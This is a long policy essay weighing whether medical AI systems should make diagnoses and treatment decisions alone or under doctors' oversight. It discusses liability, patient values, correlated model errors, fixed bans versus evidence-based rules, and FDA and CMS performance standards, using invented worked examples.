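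Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis because they are in the best position to manage that liability, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice*. A developer can retrain a model that keeps missing a disease, but a doctor can't. If doctors pay for the misses, the developer has less reason to spend money preventing them.

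Health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. In most American states, he told Tanner, the healthcare provider is liable if something goes wrong while it is using an AI tool. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, since hospitals can't easily find flaws in a model whose workings they can't see. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the FDA not to require monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

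While this dispute continues, a hospital has a financial reason to keep requiring doctors to sign off, whether or not that helps patients. If it lets the software act alone, it may have to defend that decision in court with little precedent.

### The same diagnosis can call for different treatment

Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably want different treatments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgery prevents five deaths in every 100 patients over ten years but leaves 30 with permanent incontinence. That is six cases of incontinence for each death prevented, so surgery is the better choice only for patients who consider incontinence less than one sixth as bad as death. Someone who considers it a tenth as bad should have the operation, and someone who considers it a fifth as bad should decline. A doctor could not learn how bad a patient considers incontinence from a more accurate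 diagnosis.

In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that some medical software has values built into it that might not be the patient's own. Her main example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. Doctors had spent decades learning not to impose their own priorities on patients, and relying on such software could again put other priorities ahead of the patient's.

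But this argument supports letting the patient choose, and doctors can also interfere with her choice. A surgeon who recommends an operation to everyone disregards patients' values as much as a fixed ranking does. McDougall proposed designing "value-flexible" software, which would let each patient's priorities change the ranking. Such software might follow a patient's priorities better than a doctor who has ten minutes and doesn't ask about them.

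Doctors can still help because many patients arrive without settled priorities and work out what they want by asking questions and imagining how they would live with each outcome. TechTarget reports that a framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals, circumstances and preferences. It is unclear whether patients can work out their priorities equally well with software, and the answer probably varies from one patient to another.

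The argument is much weaker for the diagnosis itself, which is a question of fact, although the choice of cut-off depends partly on values. If missing a case is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, a screening programme should accept up to ten extra false alarms for each additional case it finds. A person should be answerable for that choice and able to defend it publicly, but doesn't need to look at each photograph.

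This is the strongest argument so far for having a human decide every case that involves a real choice, provided the human is the patient or someone who speaks for her. It does not support requiring a doctor to approve a finding.

### Reasons and a chance to object

People often want to know why a decision went against them, partly because the reasons may reveal a mistake. OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, could not check the score that led a lender to refuse her a loan, because SCHUFA said the details were trade secrets. A human decision-maker could at least listen to her and reconsider. On this view, people need a right to a human decision so that they can take part in decisions about their own lives.

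*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, mainly concerns decisions by governments. Huq considered four possible justifications for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in participating and receiving reasons, and concluded that none supports a general right. Human decision-makers are often opaque too. A judge or a doctor may give a reason that she thought of afterwards, and others can't directly check whether it guided her decision. Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people to whom it assigns a 20% risk turn out to have the condition.

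In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that hospitals should ask for evidence of an AI's accuracy in the relevant setting before they ask for an explanation. He compares this to how doctors judge drugs. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They used both because they had evidence that the drugs worked.

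A plausible explanation of a medical AI system's output could mislead doctors, as a plausible explanation of a treatment's benefits once did. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, because they knew these could lead to sudden death. The explanation made sense, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But when researchers ran a randomised trial in the late 1980s, patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who did not.

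London's reply works well against the demand that doctors understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but less well when a patient wants to contest her own result. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still check whether she gave it to the right patient. Likewise, a woman whose retinal result is "rescreen in 12 months" can discover that the clinic attached someone else's photograph to her record without knowing how the model works. She does need to know what information the software used, how often it is wrong for people like her, and who can reopen her case.

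The AMA goes further, asking that clinical AI tools come with explanations that physicians and other qualified people can interpret and act on, according to Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools*. Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care* reports that the AMA also wants independent third parties, rather than developers, to determine whether a tool is explainable, and that it says intellectual property must not override patients' right to transparency. The rule on intellectual property would have helped someone in OQ's position. But strictly requiring explainability could harm patients if nobody could explain the most accurate system.

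The case for contesting decisions therefore supports having a human available on request, with access to the inputs and the power to change the result. GDPR Article 22 already provides something similar for many automated decisions. But people use such a right only when they suspect a mistake. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan knows something has gone wrong. The 25 people with retinal disease who got a negative result from IDx-DR had no reason to complain, so a right to object would have helped them very little. A clinic has to protect such patients in other ways, such as auditing a sample of negative results.

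### One mistake repeated everywhere

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, while different doctors make different ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients in different towns have the same unusual form of a disease. In one country, each patient sees a different doctor, and each doctor has a 10% chance of missing the disease, independently of the others. In another, a single model diagnoses all the patients. It fails to recognise only 5% of unusual forms like this one, but if this is one of them, it misses the disease in all 1,000 patients.

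| | 1,000 independent doctors | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients missed | 100 | 50 |
| What usually happens | Between 81 and 119 missed | None missed, or all 1,000 |
| Chance of missing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 5% |
| Average missed after a second opinion from the same kind of source | 10 | 50 |

On average, the model misses half as many people. If every missed case does equal harm and nobody gets a second opinion, the model is the better choice.

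But the harm may depend on how the misses are distributed. If the disease is infectious, the 900 or so patients whom the doctors diagnose will alert everyone else to an outbreak, whereas there may be no warning if the model misses all 1,000. A second opinion from the same model is also worth much less than one from another doctor, because it would probably be the same as the first. A second independent doctor would miss only a tenth of the 100 patients whom the first doctors missed.

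The comparison overstates the model's disadvantage in two ways. Real doctors don't err independently, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. A shared model is also easier to correct. Once its developer corrects an error, every clinic can get the fix within days, while persuading 1,000 doctors to change their habits can take years.

A rule that requires a doctor's signature may not prevent shared failure. Surveys suggest that roughly half of American physicians use the same free AI tool, OpenEvidence, according to KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026). If half of the 1,000 doctors in the example always follow one tool, and that tool fails to recognise the disease, those doctors will miss it in all 500 of their patients. The other doctors will miss it in about 50 more, so there will be about 550 missed cases even though a doctor made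 the final decision in each one.

A widely used model can also perform badly without many of its users knowing. Cognizant cites an external validation study of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. It may have performed better in other hospitals, but each would have had to measure that itself. Because the model counted as decision support, the FDA had not cleared it and only the hospitals governed its use.

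Outages and tampering can also harm many patients at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and hospitals had to postpone procedures. If a hospital has no staff who can diagnose without its software, a similar failure could also stop diagnosis. Tampering can be harder to notice because the system keeps running. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that changes too small for a person to see could make software misclassify retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. They worried particularly about tampering for profit, such as a clinic altering images to justify expensive treatment.

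These reasons do not require a person to decide each case. The best protection is to have someone answerable for the system who watches for clusters of errors and can switch it off, and enough doctors who can take over if that happens. A second system from another developer would also help if it made different errors, but a hospital would have to check that it does, because developers often train their models on similar data.

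### What patients and doctors want

People who distrust a system may avoid it. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors find 80% of cases among the people they screen and software finds 90%. The software finds more cases overall only if more than eight people come to it for every nine who would have come to a doctor. In retinal screening, however, software could increase the number of cases found, since it may reach people who would otherwise go unexamined.

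The evidence on what patients want is limited. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports polling which suggests that more adults are open to health uses of AI if a human conducts a final review. People might answer differently if they were told that the review would delay their results by a month or make them less accurate.

Thomas Ploug and colleagues dealt with this problem better in a Danish survey published in 2021. They asked people to choose between imaginary hospital AI systems with different features, so that respondents had to give up one thing to get another. Respondents cared most about a physician having final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, more than about getting an explanation of the system's decisions. This is better evidence that the preference is sincere, although the choices were hypothetical and AI has improved greatly since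 then.

Interviews can show the reasons for such preferences. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 20 people in Britain, 17 of whom said they belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. They were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all worried about some form of harm, including loss of autonomy, discrimination and lower standards of care. They thought regulators, more than doctors, should be responsible for dealing with such harm. The researchers chose participants for the variety of their views, so the study can't show how common each worry is.

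In a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none said that AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, which reports these figures, gives no sample size or method, and physicians have a personal interest in the answer. The result is a good reason to expect resistance to autonomous systems, but weak evidence about what would be best for patients.

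*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports the response of the AMA's John Whyte to Utah's prescribing pilot. Whyte wrote that trust is the foundation of medicine and that patients must trust that the technologies behind their care are safe and "subject to meaningful oversight". That seems right, but audits and the power to withdraw a system are also forms of oversight.

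Consent is a stronger argument than trust, because it doesn't depend on how many people share a preference. A competent adult may refuse an operation for a reason her doctor thinks foolish. Ploug and Søren Holm argued in *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that patients should similarly be able to refuse AI. They gave three reasons: physicians help patients form their preferences and act on them, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and a patient may reasonably worry about AI's effect on society. They later argued for a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, but said that another, independent AI system might be able to provide it. The second system would need to be independent because a second opinion from the same model would be nearly worthless.

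Patients can't exercise a right to refuse AI unless they know it is being used. Imamu Tomlinson, an emergency physician who heads the healthcare company Vituity, said in the Tom's Guide article *AI could transform healthcare for the better* that patients must know when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. He doesn't think they need to hear about every program that helps with paperwork.

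A right to refuse would also cost money, because the hospital would have to keep doctors who can do the work unaided. If only 2% of patients refused, each of those examinations might be expensive. A health service could reasonably make refusers wait longer, but it would have to tell them if the human alternative was less accurate. The argument from consent still supports a human decision for patients who request one, but it gives no reason to impose one on patients who would rather have the software's.

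### Decisions that might always stay with people

Some writers think that certain decisions should remain with people however capable AI becomes. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* calls these limits "ethical redlines" and holds that in such domains human moral agency is part of the act itself. To take an example from outside medicine, if software wrote and sent an apology without anybody's knowledge, nobody would have apologised, however good the wording was.

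Withdrawing life support is the most plausible medical candidate for a decision reserved for humans, and Tom's Guide quotes Tomlinson as saying that AI should never decide it independently. Doctors forecast how likely an unconscious patient is to recover, and then someone who speaks for her decides whether she would want to continue treatment. Software might well make better forecasts than doctors, but this is hard to establish because patients usually die after doctors withdraw life support. In the records used to train a model, the doctors' pessimism would therefore appear correct nearly every time, even if some of those patients would have recovered with continued treatment.

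Software might also help with the choice. Relatives often guess wrongly about what a patient would want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model trained on a person's writings and other records to predict which treatment she would choose. If it worked, it could protect a patient from relatives who misjudge her or have their own reasons for wanting treatment to stop. Researchers could test it on people who can still answer for themselves, but checking its predictions for people who can't would be much harder, because people's wishes sometimes change when they become seriously ill.

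These difficulties justify using such software only as evidence. The case for permanently reserving the decision for humans is that accuracy alone can't settle whether to stop treatment. Two families who accept the same forecast and know the patients' wishes equally well may still disagree about how much uncertainty to tolerate before letting someone die, and there is no correct answer to score them against. A more capable system would improve the forecast, but someone would still have to make that judgment. It is also practical for humans to make every one of these decisions, because they are much rarer than screening results and families need time to make them anyway.

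The same reasoning doesn't extend to every serious decision. Tomlinson would also bar AI from independently making any other "important decision about a patient's health", which would cover much of medicine. That includes the retinal test, which mostly answers a question of fact, even though its result can affect whether a patient keeps her sight.

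## Whether to write a fixed ban or a rule that follows the evidence

A legislature could permanently require that a person make the decision to withdraw life support, because the case for that rule doesn't depend on whether people or software make better forecasts. Few medical decisions are like that. If a law bars software from reporting a retinal photograph as normal because doctors read the photographs more accurately, the law loses its justification once software is just as accurate.

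### How a ban can outlive its reason

The main objection to fixed bans has three premises:

1. Only the system's inferior performance justifies the ban.
2. The system can improve faster than legislatures amend statutes.
3. Once the system outperforms the people who would otherwise decide, the ban increases the errors that legislators wanted it to reduce.

It follows that a ban can outlive its reason and cause the harm that legislators wrote it to prevent.

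The argument doesn't apply to a ban based on something other than performance, such as consent, but many bans are based on both. In September 2026, four members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Doctors Not AI Act, which would allow only a licensed clinician who had independently assessed the case to refuse insurance cover as medically unnecessary. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the sponsors said that automated determinations had led to denials of cancer care and hospital stays, which is a complaint about performance. But one of them, Buddy Carter, also said that AI "should never have the final say" in such a denial, an objection that doesn't depend on current error rates. If software came to make fewer wrongful denials than clinicians, the bill would lose only part of its justification.

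The second premise is usually true. The researchers who tested Google's AMIE replaced its underlying model halfway through a study of 100 patients. Legislators can also move quickly. California's legislators rewrote AB 1979 twice in a few months, but the bill had not yet passed. Once a law is in force, legislators have no deadline for revisiting it.

A law that permanently authorises an AI system has the same defect as a permanent ban, because it can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. A system that beats doctors today may do worse after a clinic buys new cameras or starts treating different patients. This is a reason to write rules that can be tightened as well as loosened.

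### The cost of waiting

As an invented example, suppose a country has one million cases a year and its clinicians get 10% of them wrong. An AI system gets 12% wrong in the first year, and its error rate then falls by a quarter each year. The last column adds four percentage points to the system's error rate, in case it does worse in real use than in tests.

| Year | Clinicians' errors | System's errors, from tests | System's errors, in real use |
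|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 67,500 | 107,500 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 50,625 | 90,625 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 37,969 | 77,969 |

If the test figures are right, the country should switch to the system after one year. A five-year ban would lead to about 154,000 avoidable errors. Letting the system decide from the start would cause 20,000 extra errors in the first year, but the country would still have about 134,000 fewer errors over the five years than under the ban. On these figures, keeping the ban too long does much more harm than allowing the system too early.

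The result changes if the last column is right. A regulator who sees only the test figures would still switch after one year. The country would then have 37,500 more errors in the second and third years than if it had kept its clinicians, and about 31,400 fewer in the fourth and fifth, a net increase of about 6,100 over the five years. The switch would increase total errors over five years if the gap were anything above about 3.8 points.

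Four points is small next to the gap in the British trial of medical chatbots, where users scored more than 60 points lower than the models alone at naming a relevant condition. KSAT's *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (2026) quotes Robert Wachter asking whether such tools "actually work" in real life, where people are under stress and may not know how to interpret the output.

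If the system kept improving at the same rate, the early switch would have resulted in about 25,000 fewer errors overall by the end of the sixth year. A regulator might accept some early harm for that reason, but the patients harmed in the second year would not be the ones who benefited in the sixth, and the improvement might stop.

Whether a rule that follows the evidence is better than a ban therefore depends on how far regulators can trust the measurements. A long ban is hard to defend if hospitals can count a system's errors in ordinary use. But if the only evidence comes from written cases, the ban may lead to far fewer avoidable errors than it appears to. With the four-point gap, a five-year ban leads to about 31,400 avoidable errors instead of 154,000.

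### What a fixed rule offers

Under a fixed rule, clinics, patients and manufacturers know in advance what the law allows. A clinic that had to follow a changing threshold might buy a system in January and lose permission to use it in June. But fixed rules are often less clear than they look. For example, it is unclear whether AB 1979 covers retinal screening. An agency that published a list of permitted tasks would give clinics a clearer answer.

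A fixed rule is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a licensed person signed each decision. Checking performance is harder. To have a good chance of confirming that a system with a 9% error rate beats clinicians with a 10% rate, researchers would need roughly 13,500 cases for the system and another 13,500 for the clinicians, if the two handled different cases. They would also have to establish the right answer in every case. However, a signature shows little about how carefully the person reviewed the decision, so the doctor who has 12 seconds for each retinal report would pass the inspection.

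Lobbying is a more serious worry, because an agency that revises a number every year gives companies a yearly opportunity to influence it. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors of a Make America Healthy Again summit in September 2026, where sponsors paid up to $300,000 and many received speaking slots on panels with senior health officials, according to KSAT. A company would find it harder to persuade a majority of legislators to repeal a statute. But legislators also listen to lobbyists when they write the statute, and doctors' organisations have an income to protect too. A fixed rule preserves the influence of whichever side was stronger when it passed. Requiring the agency to publish its data and reasons would probably limit lobbying more than fixing the number permanently.

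The best argument for a fixed rule is that human skill is hard to restore. A legislature can lift a ban in a day, but an American eye specialist needs at least eight years of training after college. If the country in the example dismissed its clinicians after one year and then discovered the four-point gap, it could not quickly return to an error rate of 10%. An uncertain regulator therefore has reason to wait longer than the expected number of errors alone would suggest.

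Reserving the final decision for doctors doesn't preserve their skill, though. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study made the final decisions throughout, and their unaided performance still declined. A legislature that wants to preserve skill should require doctors to do some cases without AI, whether or not it bans autonomous systems.

### The 60-minute rule

In aviation, one safety rule outlasted the engines that justified it. In 1953, American regulators barred twin-engine airliners from routes that took them more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. This was reasonable for piston engines, which failed fairly often. Jet engines proved far more reliable, but the limit kept twin-engine jets off the most direct ocean routes until 1985, when the Federal Aviation Administration began approving flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the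 maximum to 180 minutes in 1988.

The agency did not need a new statute, because the rule let it authorise exceptions, which it tied to measured reliability. To authorise 180 minutes, it looked for no more than about one in-flight engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. Each airline also needed approval for its own maintenance and operations.

The rule allowed exceptions, but it still lagged well behind improvements in the engines because regulators were slow to use the exceptions. Once they did, they could detect failures more easily than medical regulators often can, because a pilot knows at once when an engine stops. A patient whose retinal disease is missed may not know for a year, so a health agency using the same method would have to search for errors.

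### Four ways to write a rule that can change

Legislators who don't want a permanent ban have several alternatives, which differ most in what happens if nobody acts. This matters because legislatures and agencies are busy.

| Legal form | If nobody acts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with an expiry date | The ban ends | It ends before the system is good enough, or lawmakers renew it out of habit |
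| Ban with exemptions from a regulator | The ban continues | The regulator refuses too often |
| Statute that names a standard, with an agency setting the number | The old number stays in force | The agency relies on poor measurements or yields to lobbying |
| Time-limited experiment | The permission ends | The results do not hold elsewhere |

In the example, a ban that expired after three years would lead to about 42,500 avoidable errors if the test figures were right. If the four-point gap were real, the ban would expire just as the system overtook the clinicians. But no legislature could know that date in advance, and an expiry date doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will reconsider the ban. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Britain's Parliament renewed batches of expiring laws each year in a single act. An expiry clause would work better if lawmakers could renew the ban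 only after publishing a new comparison of the system with clinicians.

Exemptions let a regulator lift a ban one task at a time. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a House bill from January 2025 that would have let AI qualify to prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorised it and the FDA approved it. Requiring two approvals protects patients if one regulator is careless, but it also lets either one block a good system. Regulators already have a reason to be too cautious, because newspapers can name a patient killed by an exempted system, while those a refused system would have saved can't be identified.

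A statute could instead let software act alone if it causes no more serious harm than the care patients would otherwise receive, and direct an agency to set the permitted error rate for each task. Legislators would set the aim, which should change slowly, and the agency would update the error rates. In the United States, legislators would have to give the agency this power explicitly, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

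The statute also shouldn't become obsolete as a product gains autonomy. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts legislation, has a model bill for states, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, that covers informational, advisory and autonomous services. A state that used this definition wouldn't need a new law each time a system moved from advising to deciding.

The standard in negligence law already changes without legislation, because doctors must meet the standard of care of their time. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) quotes Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, predicting that AI will eventually become the standard of care, though piecemeal. Until then, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation that departs from the standard risks liability if the patient does badly. The standard therefore discourages doctors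 from being the first to follow better advice. An agency's published number could give them some protection.

Time-limited experiments, such as Utah's prescribing pilot, can supply the measurements that the other forms need. Suppose that in the first year of the example, the country let the system decide 10,000 cases and checked every one. With the four-point gap, the system would make about 600 more errors than clinicians, but researchers would learn its real error rate to within one percentage point. If the regulator then switched in the fourth year instead of the second, the country would avoid 37,500 errors. Silent running would be safer but could find only part of the gap.

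For a narrow task with errors that hospitals can count, the best of these forms seems to be a statute that sets the standard and lets an agency set the number. For broader tasks, where most of the evidence comes from written cases, a ban with exemptions for experiments is safer, because the system stays out of general use if nobody produces better evidence.

### Senator Cassidy's draft

Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the US Senate's health committee, released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026 and took comments until 1 December. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which fall to the federal office for health information technology, and higher-risk tools would face stricter scrutiny. It would also create a payment pathway for AI tools and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis.

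A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device generally has to submit the change to the FDA before selling the new version, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for such changes. The committee says that rolling reviews would bring newer, better-performing versions to patients. Patients would then be less likely to get outdated software while a newer version awaits review. But a new version can perform better on average and worse for some patients, so faster review helps only if the FDA still checks for this.

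Rolling review concerns which version of an AI system a company may sell. State law would still determine whether a clinic may act on the output without a clinician.

*The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), a letter from the advocacy group Stand for Health Freedom, asks Congress to put three protections in the statute rather than in agency guidance: a right to refuse autonomous AI, access to a human alternative and human review of important decisions. This makes sense even for someone who favours flexible rules, because a patient's right to refuse doesn't depend on the system's error rate and won't become obsolete when that rate falls. The permitted error rate, however, should be easier to change.

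### Government and doctors in autumn 2026

The public dispute that autumn was less about final decisions than it sounded. On 29 September, at the MAHA summit, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Stolberg reports in *AI is ‘better informed’ than doctors, US health secretary Kennedy says* that Kennedy also said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it would be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. A duty to consult AI would still leave the decision with the doctor. Kennedy's spokeswoman told the Associated Press that he wanted AI to help people "make better decisions with their doctors".

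Six physician organisations, including the AMA and the American College of Physicians, replied to Kennedy the next day without naming him. According to Littrell, they said that portraying AI as inherently better informed than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise and risks undermining patients' trust. They did not dispute any particular measurement. Ezekiel Emanuel, who expects AI alone to outperform doctors, also criticised Kennedy, telling the Associated Press that the health secretary "obviously doesn't understand how AI works", because a model trained on medical literature will mostly repeat the medical expertise that Kennedy distrusts.

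The administration's plans went further than Kennedy's speech. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Trump administration pushes for AI physicians*, a summary of a June Washington Post report, describes officials' work on a regulatory pathway for independent AI physicians. At the time, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to the Post report as quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. IDx-DR is consistent with this if a screening test doesn't count as practising medicine.

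Federal health agencies were also rethinking what evidence to require. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper that suggested judging medical devices that use generative AI by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA was also considering a competence test that combines extensive benchmarks with validation in real clinical settings. The validation could reveal a gap like the one in the example. In Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*, Stephanie Carlton of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services compares the benchmarks to a medical degree and the validation to a residency. She wants AI to reach a "better-than-today standard". Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, said he was certain that the evidence standard for generative AI would change, because the current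 one fits it badly.

Healthcare providers wanted developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, and told the FDA that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). It is reasonable to make developers pay for the testing. But if the FDA set the permitted error rate this way, it would be relying on measurements by the companies with the most to gain, so someone independent would need to check those measurements.

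The medical organisations combined arguments about evidence with arguments that evidence could not settle. In June, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) proposed model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against licensing AI independently. In August, a position paper from the American College of Physicians likewise treated AI as a supplement to physicians' judgment and urged physicians to prevent deskilling (Psychiatric Times, *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice*, 2026).

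But at the event that Fierce Healthcare covered, the AMA's John Whyte asked that AI meet the same evidence standards as other healthcare interventions, and under the AMA's October framework, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence. These positions are compatible only if the authority AI can earn does not include deciding alone, or if physician oversight can mean supervising a system without approving each case. Laura Adams, a senior adviser at the National Academy of Medicine, took the second view at the same event. She said that reviewing every AI decision could cause needless delay where AI already performs well, as in image analysis, and that the aim should be to find out when a clinician's involvement improves outcomes.

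## How to set the performance threshold

A statute that lets software act alone once it performs well enough leaves an agency to decide what "well enough" means. The agency must choose whom to compare the software with, what to measure, how to weigh each kind of error, how large a shortfall to tolerate, how many patients to test, and in which groups of patients the standard must hold. Changing any one of these choices can change whether the software passes.

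### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, covers most of these choices. It is nonbinding and contains 26 questions. The agency stresses that the paper is not draft guidance, proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing procedures, but monitoring after sale may need new authority. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes instead that the whole approach would almost certainly require new legislation.

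The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance". That could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later.

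The FDA would grade the risk of each software function on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries much more, although the software only supplies information. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is rated less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

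A sentence telling the patient to talk to her doctor would not make directive advice less directive. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output. Riskier functions would need stronger evidence, but Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify how strong it must be for each part of the grid. The grid therefore ranks systems without setting a threshold for any of them.

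For the evidence itself, the FDA proposes to assess software somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. People can put so many different questions to a chatbot that testing a representative sample may be impractical, as Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports. Doctors also qualify without facing every situation they will meet. The software would first take tests that involve no patients. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists five dimensions of competence:

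- clinical knowledge;
- analytic ability, such as gathering the right facts and calculating a dose;
- safe behaviour, such as recognising an emergency and admitting uncertainty;
- communication;
- generalisability, which means performing reliably across different patients and repeated questions.

Software that plans and carries out several steps by itself would face further tests, such as whether it stops for a human check before an irreversible action. Developers would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

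The next stage, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, would check performance in real care or conditions close to it. A developer might run the software on old patient records, run it in a hospital without using its results in care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge how it handles real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time. The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every product.

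### A panel or a typical doctor

For many products, the FDA suggests two possible comparators, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026): a panel of qualified clinicians whose shared view represents the standard of care, or the median practising clinician. These standards can be very different. Suppose three doctors each get 80% of diagnoses right and make their mistakes independently. At least two of them will be right in about 90% of cases. Software that gets 85% right would be better than each doctor but worse than the panel. Real doctors share some mistakes, so the panel's advantage would usually be smaller.

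Software also can't outscore a panel whose consensus is the answer key, because it is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the panel. To find out whether software outperforms experts, researchers need another source of truth, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness.

A threshold set at the median doctor's performance can reject software that would reduce the total number of missed cases. Suppose five doctors with equal numbers of patients find 60%, 80%, 82%, 84% and 86% of cases. Their median is 82%, but their average is 78.4%. Software that finds 80% would fall below the median, yet replacing all five doctors with it would mean fewer missed cases overall. The patients of the three best doctors would get worse care, however. An agency that wants to reduce total harm should use the average. If it wants to make sure no patient gets worse care, it needs to know what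 care each patient would otherwise get.

The FDA leaves open whether to compare the software with generalists or specialists. The choice should depend on who would otherwise make the decision. A retinal test in a primary care clinic should be compared with a primary care doctor, a referral or no examination, while software in an eye hospital should be compared with eye specialists. If doctors already use the software as an adviser, its performance alone should be compared with that of doctors using it.

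### When "today" means no doctor

In a roadmap for clinical AI published on 13 November 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs America's largest public health insurance programmes, calls for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that CMS argues policymakers should weigh AI's risks against the delays, uneven quality and avoidable errors of present care. The roadmap is not binding (National Law Review, 2026), but CMS decides what Medicare pays for, so its standard could influence what clinics buy even if the FDA never adopts it.

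The two standards can give opposite answers. The FDA suggests comparing AI with clinicians doing the same task, whereas "today" includes patients for whom no clinician does it. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a district have diabetic retinal disease. Each year, 400 of them see a specialist, who finds 95% of cases. Screening software in primary care finds 87% and would reach 800 people, including those 400.

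| | People with disease examined | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists today | 400 | 380 |
| Software in primary care | 800 | 696 |
| Specialists for the 400, software for the other 400 | 800 | 728 |

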